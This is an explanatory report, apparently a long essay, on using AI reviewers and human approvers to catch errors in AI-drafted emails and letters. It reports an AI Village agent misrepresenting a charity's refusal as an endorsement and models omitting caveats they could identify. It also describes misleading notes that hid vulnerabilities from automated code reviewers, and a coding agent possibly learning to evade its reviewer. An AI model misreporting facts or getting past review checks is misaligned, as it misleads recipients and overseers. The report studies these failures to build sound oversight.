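Giving the reviewer the past exchanges almost doubled its catch rate and cut false alarms by about a quarter. Objecting more often would have raised both, so the extra context seems to have improved the reviewer's judgement. However, some of the gain came from naming errors more precisely. When Chen and colleagues checked only whether the reviewer had identified the right one of five broad domains, such as clinical reasoning, the catch rate rose less, from 57.5% to 64.4%, and precision rose from 46.7% to 59.5%.

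The results are less encouraging for a clinic deciding which drafts to hold. The physician found errors in 57 of the 100 drafts. The reviewer flagged 43 drafts without the past exchanges and 36 with them, so even with that context it must have missed at least 21 faulty drafts.

The sampling probably inflates the catch rate relative to daily use. Chen and colleagues chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged drafts, but the automated reviewer had flagged only about a fifth of the full set of 1,570. Unflagged drafts are therefore underrepresented in the sample, and any errors in them are ones the reviewer missed. Precision should be less affected because it depends only on flagged drafts. A single physician also supplied all the labels, so the study can't show how often a second physician would have agreed, which matters most for codes that involve taste.

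Many of the codes concern completeness or tone rather than fact, such as "Incomplete Response to Patient Query", "Lack of Empathy" and "Message Too Short". Past replies are good evidence of how a clinic usually answers, but they contain no facts about the new patient. If a draft misreports a potassium result, the reviewer needs the laboratory record to catch the error, not five replies to other patients. The study is therefore strong evidence that a reviewer benefits from relevant context, but only indirect evidence about catching confident factual errors.

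Chen and colleagues also compared the 132 drafts that clinicians had used with the 1,438 they had not. The automated reviewer found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused one. Missed referrals to more urgent care and missing safety instructions were relatively more common in the used drafts. But the reviewer found only 36 errors in those drafts, so one or two cases could account for the difference.

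### Three ways to check the Heifer email

An AI Village email called a benefits tool "Heifer International validated" after an agent had mistaken a refusal for an endorsement. The error shows how much a review depends on what the reviewer can read. The email also described the tool as "deploying globally", which could mean that either Heifer or the agents were deploying it. A reviewer has to decide which meaning to check before looking for evidence, and the charity that received the email would probably have assumed that Heifer was involved. Another email, to GiveDirectly, added that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed.

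Nobody ran the three reviews below. The table gives the verdicts that each reviewer could have justified from its sources.

| Claim | Text only | Web search | Sender's inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heifer validated the tool | No basis for a verdict | Probably not found | Contradicted |
| Heifer is deploying the tool | No basis for a verdict | Probably not found | Contradicted |
| Heifer tested its loading speed | No basis for a verdict | Probably not found | Not found |

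A reviewer that saw only the text could object that "validated" is vague and ask for a source, but it would have had the same reason to object if Heifer really had endorsed the tool.

A web search would have confirmed that Heifer is a real charity that works on poverty, which makes the claim more plausible but doesn't prove it. Finding nothing about the tool would have proved little, because charities seldom publish their opinions of unsolicited software. If the agents had put their claim on a website, a careless reviewer might have counted that page as support.

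According to Tekofsky, both agents that heard from Heifer had received refusals, so the evidence needed to check the claim was in the inbox. A literal reviewer might choose "not found" for the validation claim, since a charity could test a tool and still decline it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misread its refusal in much the same way. Either verdict would justify holding the email, because it claimed an endorsement that neither letter contained.

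A reviewer with inbox access still has to search well. A search for "Heifer validated" would mostly return the agents' own emails, which repeated the claim dozens of times. The reviewer needs to look for messages from Heifer and give them more weight than anything the agents wrote about Heifer. It also needs access to both agents' inboxes, in case either received a yes. To check the loading speed, it also needs the agents' work records, which would show that OpenAI's o3 ran the test.

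A reviewer that can search a whole inbox can also read unrelated private mail. An organisation could limit this by having ordinary software fetch only the correspondence with the person or company named in the draft.

### Where sources fall short

Some true statements aren't recorded anywhere. If a draft says "as we agreed on the phone" and nobody took notes, the reviewer should answer "not found" and leave the question to whoever made the call. Chen and colleagues met the same problem in clinics, where the automated reviewer was notably poor at catching violations of procedures that staff know but have never written down.

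Models sometimes reach a verdict on a claim even when they haven't been given evidence for it. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 claims with only passages that annotators had written for other claims. One model still reached a verdict on 43 of the claims, and a larger one on 21. Most of these verdicts were correct, perhaps because some passages happened to be relevant or because the models already knew the answer. A reviewer that judges claims without evidence may do well on public facts but badly on the details of a customer's account.

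Omissions are harder to catch because the reviewer has no claim to look up. In Ryan and colleagues' main scenario, a 23-year-old woman taking isotretinoin for acne thinks she may be pregnant. The drug can seriously harm a developing baby, and the pharmacists wanted her to stop immediately. GPT-4o's reply first advised stopping after a positive pregnancy test and only at the end advised stopping at once. It also understated the importance of folic acid. When GPT-4o was asked to check its own reply, it identified 13 claims and judged them all true. A separate prompt asking for contradictions did not reveal the conflicting advice about when to stop.

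A reviewer can look for omissions by working from the source to the draft, listing what the guideline or policy says the recipient must know and checking the message for each item. With isotretinoin, the first item would be to stop the drug now. This method requires somebody to choose the right guideline, and it won't reveal anything the guideline leaves out.

Sources can also be wrong. A reviewer that trusted the AI Village agents' own notes could have found support for both the false endorsement and the refusal. Documents that copy the same mistake shouldn't count as separate evidence, and Hobbs and Hinson's checker counts evidence with a shared origin only once. The choice of source can change the result even when the source contains nothing false. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the biographical claims that web searches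 supported.

A reviewer can also ignore a correct source. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that models grading answers often failed to follow the reference answer provided when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. The experiments created these conflicts deliberately and covered only question answering, but the same conflict arises when a company has just changed its refund policy. Its reviewer may check a draft against the old policy learned in training instead of the new one in its prompt.

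A genuine quotation can also fail to support the sentence that cites it. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a procedure in which two models proposed quotations for or against a claim, software checked that each quotation appeared in the supplied text, and another model judged what it showed. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. An unrelated passage in the supplied text identified the source of a different statement as "a prank website called React 365". Both proposing models quoted it as evidence against the vegan claim and the judging model agreed, so the procedure declared the claim refuted, even though the only connection was the number 365. Software can easily catch an invented quotation, but deciding whether a real one is relevant takes judgement, and in this case the same model filled all three roles and made the same error in each.

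A reviewer can also be too strict. Another claim named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The supplied passage described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The smallest model tested accepted the claim, while two larger ones answered that there was not enough information. Accepting the claim seems sensible for a news story, but the larger models' answer would be right for a letter accusing a named person of a crime.

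### Does evidence matter more than the choice of reviewer?

Kumar and colleagues tested this by changing the reviewer and the evidence separately. In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not give enough information. A reviewer that saw only this careful-sounding answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When given the passages, it pointed to a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

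Three reviewers, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source documents and 77.5% to 79.5% with them. Providing the documents raised accuracy by about 20 points, while the choice of reviewer changed it by about 2, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

The test somewhat favours reviewers who have the evidence. The human labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, so a reviewer without the document has to guess what it contains. This is realistic for claims about a customer's account or a private letter, but a capable reviewer's memory is more useful for well-known public facts. The researchers work for a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions they drew from their theory failed, so the measurements deserve more trust than the theory.

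The benefit of evidence also varied between tasks. When given the source article for news summaries, the reviewer flagged 31% of correct sentences, down from 80% without it, but also caught slightly fewer errors. On one set of dialogues, the supporting material raised balanced accuracy by only 2.5 points.

The choice of reviewer can matter a good deal once reviewers have the evidence. On a second dataset of AI-written answers, Kumar and colleagues' three reviewers had F1 scores of 18.5% to 21.7% without the source and 33.6% to 47.6% with it. With the source, the best reviewer scored 14 points higher than the worst, a larger gap than the 12 points between the worst reviewer with the source and the best without it.

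Usmanova and colleagues' results also support this. Replacing search results with well-chosen evidence raised accuracy by at least 14 points on all four collections. Switching from the smaller Llama model to one almost nine times its size, with both using search results, added 18 points on one collection but only 1 to 6 on the others.

Pavlíček and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the choice of reviewer matters. They gave four open models the same evidence for 300 claims, and the number each judged correctly ranged from 99 to 186. The smallest model did best, beating a model three times its size from the same family by 30 claims. The models differed mainly in how often they gave a definite verdict. When they did, all four were right between 72% and 81% of the time. The researchers had developed their prompt with the smallest model and turned off step-by-step reasoning, so a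 different set-up might have changed the ranking. Using a judging model from another developer did not make the longer procedure's verdicts more reliable.

A firm that has to choose should therefore spend first on getting the right record to the reviewer. No model, however capable, can work out what Heifer wrote in a private email it hasn't been given. The choice of reviewer then largely determines how many of the remaining mistakes are missed errors and how many are false alarms. On a sample of nearly 3,000 claims, with the same documents, one of Hobbs and Hinson's component models accepted 89.5% of supported claims and caught 67.8% of unsupported ones. Another accepted 79.7% and caught 79.5%. Their balanced accuracies differed by only one point, so a firm could not use that score alone to decide which model suited its messages.

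## Telling the reviewer to find fault, and acting on what it finds

The wording of the request also affects how many errors a reviewer misses and how many false alarms it raises. "Improve this email", "Is this email accurate?" and "Find reasons this email is wrong" are different tasks, even for the same model with the same draft and records.

### Improve, check or find fault

The shop's email gives a refund as £84, but the payment system shows £48. A model asked to improve the email may make it warmer and leave the £84 in place, since the request doesn't mention facts. A neutral request to check the email does mention them, but a model can answer it with a general verdict such as "this looks accurate". The adversarial instruction requires the reviewer to name a specific fault or report that it found none.

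*Meet Jules’ sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) reports that Google's coding agent Jules puts every change it proposes through an adversarial review before the user sees it. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) recounts how Google researchers, using a model as an adversarial reviewer, found an error in a cryptography paper that people had missed. One success doesn't show how many false objections such a reviewer raises on sound papers.

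Related experiments suggest that models often don't mention a fault when nobody asks about it, though direct comparisons of the three requests on outgoing messages are lacking. *RPCBench* (2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that rested on a flawed premise. On average, the models noticed the flaw about 52% of the time. Once they noticed it, most could locate it and respond sensibly.

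Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistics about companies that had adopted AI, which showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. The models pointed this out in at least 91.7% of answers when the prompt called for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it called for practical advice. When Okumura then asked each model to reconsider its advice "from the perspective of causal relationships", they gave the warning in 71.4% to 100% of answers. The models evidently could identify the problem but left it out of practical advice. A drafter might likewise fail to mention a weakness in a sales letter that it could identify if asked.

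Okumura's request named the kind of error to look for, which helps more than a general instruction to find fault. The evidence was also too weak in all six scenarios, so a model that always objected would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that a specific request produces real objections, but it doesn't measure how many false ones it also produces.

### More findings, more false alarms

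In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) varied the guidelines for OpenAI's automated code reviewer, from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. With looser guidelines, the reviewer caught more real bugs but also made more spurious comments.

In a small test in *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that pressing a model to reconsider can backfire. The model judged 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a repaired one. When they asked it to revisit its verdicts in light of possible concerns, it changed seven, and five of those changes wrongly flagged a repaired function as vulnerable.

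Trębacz and colleagues use a simple formula to decide whether a finding is worth raising. Let $p$ be the probability that the finding is correct. Its expected value is

$$p \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - (1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Here $C_{\text{saved}}$ is the harm that a correct finding avoids, $C_{\text{verification}}$ is the effort of having a person check it, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the further harm if it is wrong. Suppose checking takes two minutes and a false alarm wastes another three. If a wrong refund amount would lead to an hour of correspondence for the shop, the finding is worth raising when $p$ exceeds about 8%. For a clumsy phrase that would waste three minutes, $p$ has to exceed 83%. A reviewer should therefore report an objection to the amount even when it is doubtful, and leave out most objections to style even when it is fairly sure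 of them.

OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. This choice suits code, where tests can still catch errors the reviewer missed and programmers can fix them later. An organisation that can't recall its letters has reason to accept more false alarms on the claims that matter most.

### CriticGPT

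Developers can also train a model to find fault. In an early version, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that people found flaws in text summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, which was built from a GPT-4 model mainly to review computer code, so most of its results apply to messages only by analogy.

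To train CriticGPT, OpenAI needed programs with known faults. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as though they had caught it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

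CriticGPT also used a search that generated 28 candidate critiques, forcing the model to quote a passage and comment on it in each one. The search then chose the critique with the best combination of predicted quality and number of comments. When OpenAI gave more weight to the number of comments, critiques became more thorough but included more invented faults. Requiring five problems in every email would probably have the same effect.

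CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when each was prompted to write a critique, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their specialist knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. They estimate that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT's catch rate.

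The evidence is less clear for errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. McAleese and colleagues report in their abstract that raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* gives the same figure for a preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT, rather than over humans.

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still call the rate "quite high". They also tested teams in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. The teams' critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone. They were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own critiques and contained fewer invented faults.

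The closest result to reviewing correspondence comes from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. CriticGPT reviewed many of them, and where it reported a problem, a contractor re-checked the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques marked down "flawless" answers to a similar extent only 6% of the time.

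The comparison favours CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a written objection may sway the reader. Even so, CriticGPT found real faults that a first reader had missed. About three quarters of its objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

### Trained critics since 2024

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic when another model used its comments to correct a program, a more practical test than human rankings. Repeated rounds of critique and revision produced relative improvements of up to 106.1% on difficult coding benchmarks. This method is hard to apply to letters because no test suite can confirm that a revised letter is correct.

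OpenAI's newer code reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, while CriticGPT saw only a question and an answer. Trębacz and colleagues found that this access helped a general model catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and that training the model specifically for review helped further. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate only approximates precision, because a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. When the code was written entirely by OpenAI's own coding agent, 46% of comments led to a change, compared with 53% for code written by people. The reviewer and the agent share an underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the agent is learning to get around the reviewer.

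In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find serious faults in AI research papers. A finding counts towards precision only if its premises are correct and it threatens one of the paper's main claims, so a true but trivial objection lowers precision. The catch rate is the share of known serious faults that the reviewer raises. The last two rows show the results of training with part of the reward removed.

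| Reviewer | Precision | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |
| PaperCritic, no reward for correct premises | 13.1% | 53.0% | 17.6% |
| PaperCritic, no reward for covering known faults | 65.0% | 10.3% | 13.2% |

(Ryu and colleagues calculated each score separately for every paper and then averaged, so F1 doesn't follow exactly from the other two columns.)

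PaperCritic, with about 4 billion parameters, has the highest F1, but an organisation worried about missed errors might still prefer Claude Opus 5, which raised nearly three quarters of the known faults. The last two rows show that training can easily produce a reviewer that objects to everything or to almost nothing. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) found a milder version of this trade-off in a mathematics critic, whose precision and catch rate moved in opposite directions when the researchers changed the rewards.

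The scores also depend on which model grades the findings. The scores in the table use GPT-5.4 as the grader. With Gemini 3.8 Flash instead, Claude's catch rate fell to 54.2%, while PaperCritic's scores hardly changed. Training on research papers raised the small model's catch rate on legal contracts, which are closer to business correspondence, from 15.0% to 37.3%, but its precision on them was only 14.7%. A firm shouldn't assume that a critic trained for one kind of document will work well on another.

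### The oncology-guideline audit

Models told to find fault have also found errors in text that specialists had already published. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) audited 28 German cancer guidelines updated in 2025. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to act as a medical editor and list suspected errors in language and content. OpenAI's o4-mini-high then checked and filtered the list, and the researchers verified what remained.

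The audit found a median of 16.5 formal errors per guideline, mostly grammatical mistakes but also misspelt names of diseases and chemotherapy protocols. Knauer and colleagues counted content errors separately and found some in most of the guidelines. None posed an immediate danger to life, but several could have affected treatment. One, a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score used in chronic myeloid leukaemia, could have classed a high-risk patient as low-risk.

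Knauer and colleagues did not search the guidelines for errors the models had missed, so the share of errors the models caught is unknown. The set-up also can't show what the second model contributed, because it worked only from the first model's list. People wrote the guidelines, so the audit is indirect evidence about AI drafts.

In another part of the study, Knauer and colleagues asked the two models to propose updates to a lymphoma guideline, without telling them to audit their sources. The models copied an invalid trial number, NCT0308190, from a published paper. NCT numbers have eight digits and this one has seven, so a reviewer could have spotted the error without a search. The two tasks differed in much more than the instruction, so comparing them doesn't test the instruction's effect, but the example shows how an error in a source can pass into a draft when the model isn't asked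 to question it.

### Reviewers that trust assurances

A reviewer told to find fault may still trust claims in its material about what has already been checked. Liu and Gao tested this in their main experiment by having models look for security flaws in 916 pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable version and a repaired one. The models also received notes in the style of a code-analysis tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

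False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because the models looked for the missing check and found it. The models could have checked either kind of note against the code, but they were much more likely to dispute a warning than an assurance.

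Extra instructions did not reliably solve the problem. The most promising one presented each assurance as a claim to verify and raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain did not recur on new functions. Checking each note in a separate call and then showing the reviewer the notes that had failed worked better, raising one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, which was not statistically significant. In the preliminary test, a checklist reduced the number of pairs the model judged correctly from ten to five or six out of 30. After working through the listed items, the model was more likely to declare a function safe.

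These experiments covered only code, but correspondence contains many similar assurances. A drafter may add a note that it has checked all figures against the payment system, or write in the email itself that the legal team has approved the terms. In the AI Village, the agents' shared notes described a charity's refusal as validation. A reviewer is likely to question a note reading "this figure may be wrong" and accept one reading "confirmed", although the second is more dangerous if it is false.

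Outsiders can exploit this weakness. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which misleading descriptions of code changes, refined over several attempts, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. They also cite evidence that removing unverifiable comments protects a reviewer better than telling it to distrust them. An organisation can likewise remove the drafter's notes, but an assurance that is part of the message has to stay, so the reviewer has to treat "our legal team has approved this" as another claim and look for the approval.

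### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge, human or model, decides between them. Each debater is meant to expose the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. McAleese and colleagues describe experiments in which debate helped judges answer reading-comprehension questions, and in which judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. They also suggest that a single critique may be much weaker than a longer exchange.

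Most of those experiments used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debate is useful there because the debaters can point the judge to the relevant passages. The nearest equivalent in correspondence is a claim that depends on a long contract or a large case file. One model could argue that a clause supports the draft, and another could argue that it doesn't.

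For most factual claims in a letter, debate adds little. A judge who can open the payment system doesn't need two models to argue about whether the refund was £84 or £48. If nobody has the record, the more persuasive model may be wrong. The models can also share a mistake, as when both sides of Pavlíček and colleagues' quotation procedure used the same irrelevant passage about a prank website. A firm could therefore use debate only for disagreements about what a document means.

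### What to give the reviewer

No experiment has tested the whole arrangement described below on outgoing messages. It combines measures that separately have some support, and the rest is based on judgement.

The reviewer should receive the finished draft, the recipient's question, the records relevant to the draft's claims, and the current version of any policy the draft mentions. To catch omissions, it also needs a list of what a message of this type must tell the recipient. The organisation should withhold the drafting conversation, the drafter's statements about its own accuracy, and any earlier review. An earlier review could anchor the reviewer to its findings, a risk Knauer and colleagues acknowledge in their own audit.

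The instruction can be short. It should tell the reviewer to look for reasons the message is wrong, unsupported or misleading by omission, to ignore style, and to return an empty list if it finds nothing. The reviewer needs that last option because many drafts will have no serious errors, and if it has to report something, it will report a false error in those drafts.

Each finding then needs enough detail for somebody else to settle it:

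| Part of the finding | Example |
|---|---|
| Quoted claim | "have refunded £84" |
| Reason | The amount does not match the payment record |
| Evidence | Payment system, refund for this order: £48 |
| Severity | High: the customer will expect £36 more than the shop has paid |

CriticGPT also attached each comment to a quotation from the text, which shows the reader which passage is in dispute. Ordinary software can confirm that the quoted claim appears in the draft and the quoted evidence in the record, and return the finding to the reviewer if either quotation is missing. When the draft omits something, the reviewer quotes the rule or policy that requires it. If the reviewer looked for a record and found none, it should name the places it searched.

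Severity should depend on what happens if the recipient acts on the error. Knauer and colleagues graded content errors in a similar way, from those with no consequence to those that could directly harm a patient. A wrong digit is trivial in an old reference number but serious in a drug dose.

### Send, revise or hold

The findings lead to one of three verdicts, and a fixed rule is a better way to choose between them than the reviewer's general impression. The organisation can then become stricter about refunds, for example, without editing the prompt and risking other changes in the reviewer's behaviour.

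The verdict is *send* if there are no findings, or only minor ones. It is *revise* if a finding matters and the record supplies the correct fact, as with the £48 refund. It is *hold* if a serious claim has no support in the record, if two records conflict, or if the correction would change what the organisation is promising. Someone with the right authority has to settle a hold. For example, if the shop had promised £84 on the phone, the payment system would show only what the shop had paid, and changing the email to £48 would hide the real mistake.

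To revise a message, the drafter receives the complete finding and changes the disputed claim and anything that depends on it. Poor findings can make this step useless. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), comments from a weaker model raised a stronger model's success rate on its first attempt from 71.67% to 75.00%, but in a separate comparison that allowed 16 attempts, the worst critiques left the stronger model slightly below its unaided score. *ReCrit* (2026), which tested models on scientific questions, also found that accuracy could fall after a critic's feedback. Special training reversed this, but most drafting models have not had it.

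### Leiske v. Kidd and the need to check repairs

People also make repairs that leave the error in place. A letter from Delaware's Court of Chancery, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), describes an example from a dispute over the advance payment of legal costs. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged the next day that the firm had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. The lawyer also filed a corrected brief.

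The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. It still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage others' interests almost always have a personal financial stake in the organisations they serve. The decision is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such principle. On 29 January, the lawyer wrote to the court again and insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported the arguments.

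Vice Chancellor Lori Will was not persuaded. In July, she wrote that the lawyer had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis", and ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the court later ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and excused the firm because of its policy and training. Brinsa adds that the lawyer had delegated the original citation check and then filed the brief without rechecking the citations.

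A reviewer that looked only for false quotations would have passed the corrected brief, because removing the quotation marks had turned the quotations into paraphrases. The wording of the finding matters for the same reason. Somebody who reads "This quotation is fabricated" may just delete the quotation marks, but if the finding is "*Perconti* does not contain this principle", with the relevant page attached, they can see that they need to remove the sentence or cite a different authority.

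Every revised draft needs two checks. The first goes through each earlier finding in a separate call, comparing the new wording with the evidence to see whether the false claim is gone. The second is a review of the whole message by a reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier findings, because a repair can create a new error elsewhere. For example, if the drafter corrects £84 to £48 but leaves "your full refund" in the next paragraph, that phrase may now be wrong.

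### Limits and failures

Two revisions are a reasonable limit for messages. Xie and colleagues' results support repeated revision when a trained critic reviews code, but in Song's follow-up a second round of review added false alarms. If a serious finding remains after the second revision, the message goes on hold, and whoever resolves the finding should see the original draft and both revisions, in case the original was right.

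The system also needs a rule for failed reviews, because a reviewer call can time out or return something that software can't read. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small critic for misreported table data that produced malformed verdicts when its developers skipped a preparatory stage of training. Badly written software might treat such a reply as containing no objections and send the message. An empty list of objections should count as a clean review only if it arrives in the expected form and the reviewer confirms that it received the draft and the records. Otherwise, the system should retry once and hold the message if the retry also fails. An organisation may decide to send routine notes without review, but it should record that no review took place.

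## People as the last reviewers

Messages that the reviewer holds go to a person. Some organisations go further and have an employee approve every AI draft, as Stanford Health Care does with its replies to patients. That employee is the last person who can catch an error that the drafter made and the reviewer missed.

### What a person adds

An employee who took a customer's call knows what the two of them agreed, even if nobody wrote it down. People who know the subject can also recognise a mistake that looks normal to anyone else. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that turns spoken consultations into clinical notes. In one test, the software recorded an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would notice this immediately, but a receptionist might not.

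A person can also answer for the message. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, Mullen (2026) quotes an earlier High Court ruling that lawyers in England who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research, and solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, supports a similar rule for doctors. They should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation, other than that the system produced it, and should record that reason.

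Accountability gives a human reviewer a reason to check carefully but doesn't guarantee that they will. People tend to check less when a machine has already given an answer.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision software.

Fluent text probably makes errors harder for reviewers to catch. Clumsy wording and gaps in logic prompt a reader to slow down, but an AI draft may have neither, even when its facts are wrong. Sánchez considers it plausible that assured language conveys more confidence than a model's output deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. Written conclusions also take a lot of work to check. A doctor can inspect in seconds a spot that software has marked on an image, but checking a written diagnosis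 takes much the same reasoning as making one.

Time pressure adds to the problem, because people become less vigilant when they are tired, interrupted or overloaded. An employee with 60 drafts to approve before lunch can read all of them for tone but can't check each one against the payment system.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Sánchez thinks the clearest estimate of automation bias comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

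| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, experience made almost no difference. An organisation therefore can't tell its careful approvers from its careless ones by how they handle correct drafts.

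The specific numbers don't apply to office work. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the drop reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions when they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the other half. The training therefore didn't fully protect doctors from errors in the suggestions. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, it can't show whether they would have done worse.

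People may defer to confident advice whoever gives it. In another experiment, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert, and the doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. An employee may therefore be just as vulnerable to wrong advice in an AI draft when a trusted colleague presents it as their own work.

People can also reject good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors, those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on complex written cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that some doctors had dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they didn't test this. A human reviewer could likewise dismiss a correct finding about an email because the draft matches what they already believe.

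### Where human editing works

The most favourable evidence comes from dictated medical notes. O'Kane and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. They don't say whether these are percentages of notes or of errors, but the reduction is large either way.

Human editors are well suited to catching speech recognition errors, because a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence and a clinician who was in the room remembers what was said. An employee approving an AI-drafted email about an account they have never looked at has neither advantage. The result is good evidence that people catch errors when they know the facts independently, but much weaker evidence that they catch errors in polished text about unfamiliar facts.

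Notes that a language model writes from a recording are closer to AI-drafted messages. O'Kane and colleagues report that 1.47% of the notes' sentences contained invented content, and that the notes left out relevant information from 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. Researchers classed 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions as capable of changing a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Omissions may be particularly hard for human editors to catch, as they are for models.

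### Pinsent Masons

Court rulings can show in detail how a human review failed, because judges can require lawyers to explain themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 suspected or confirmed UK cases by October 2026. Such cases can't show how often review fails, because a false citation that a colleague removes in time doesn't lead to a ruling.

In March 2026, the law firm Pinsent Masons asked the High Court in London to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a replacement and release the outgoing practitioner from liability. The judge, Mullen, asked what power the court had to grant a release in a liquidation. The firm replied on 30 March that the power was in Rule 12.37(5) of the insolvency rules, and set out the text. Mullen looked up the rule and found that it deals with who may apply and does not mention release.

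An AI program the firm was piloting had invented the text. On 20 March, a junior solicitor, whom the ruling calls Lawyer A, had asked the program exactly what the rule said. The answer included a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website. Lawyer A emailed the wording to a senior associate, Samantha Poulton, without mentioning AI.

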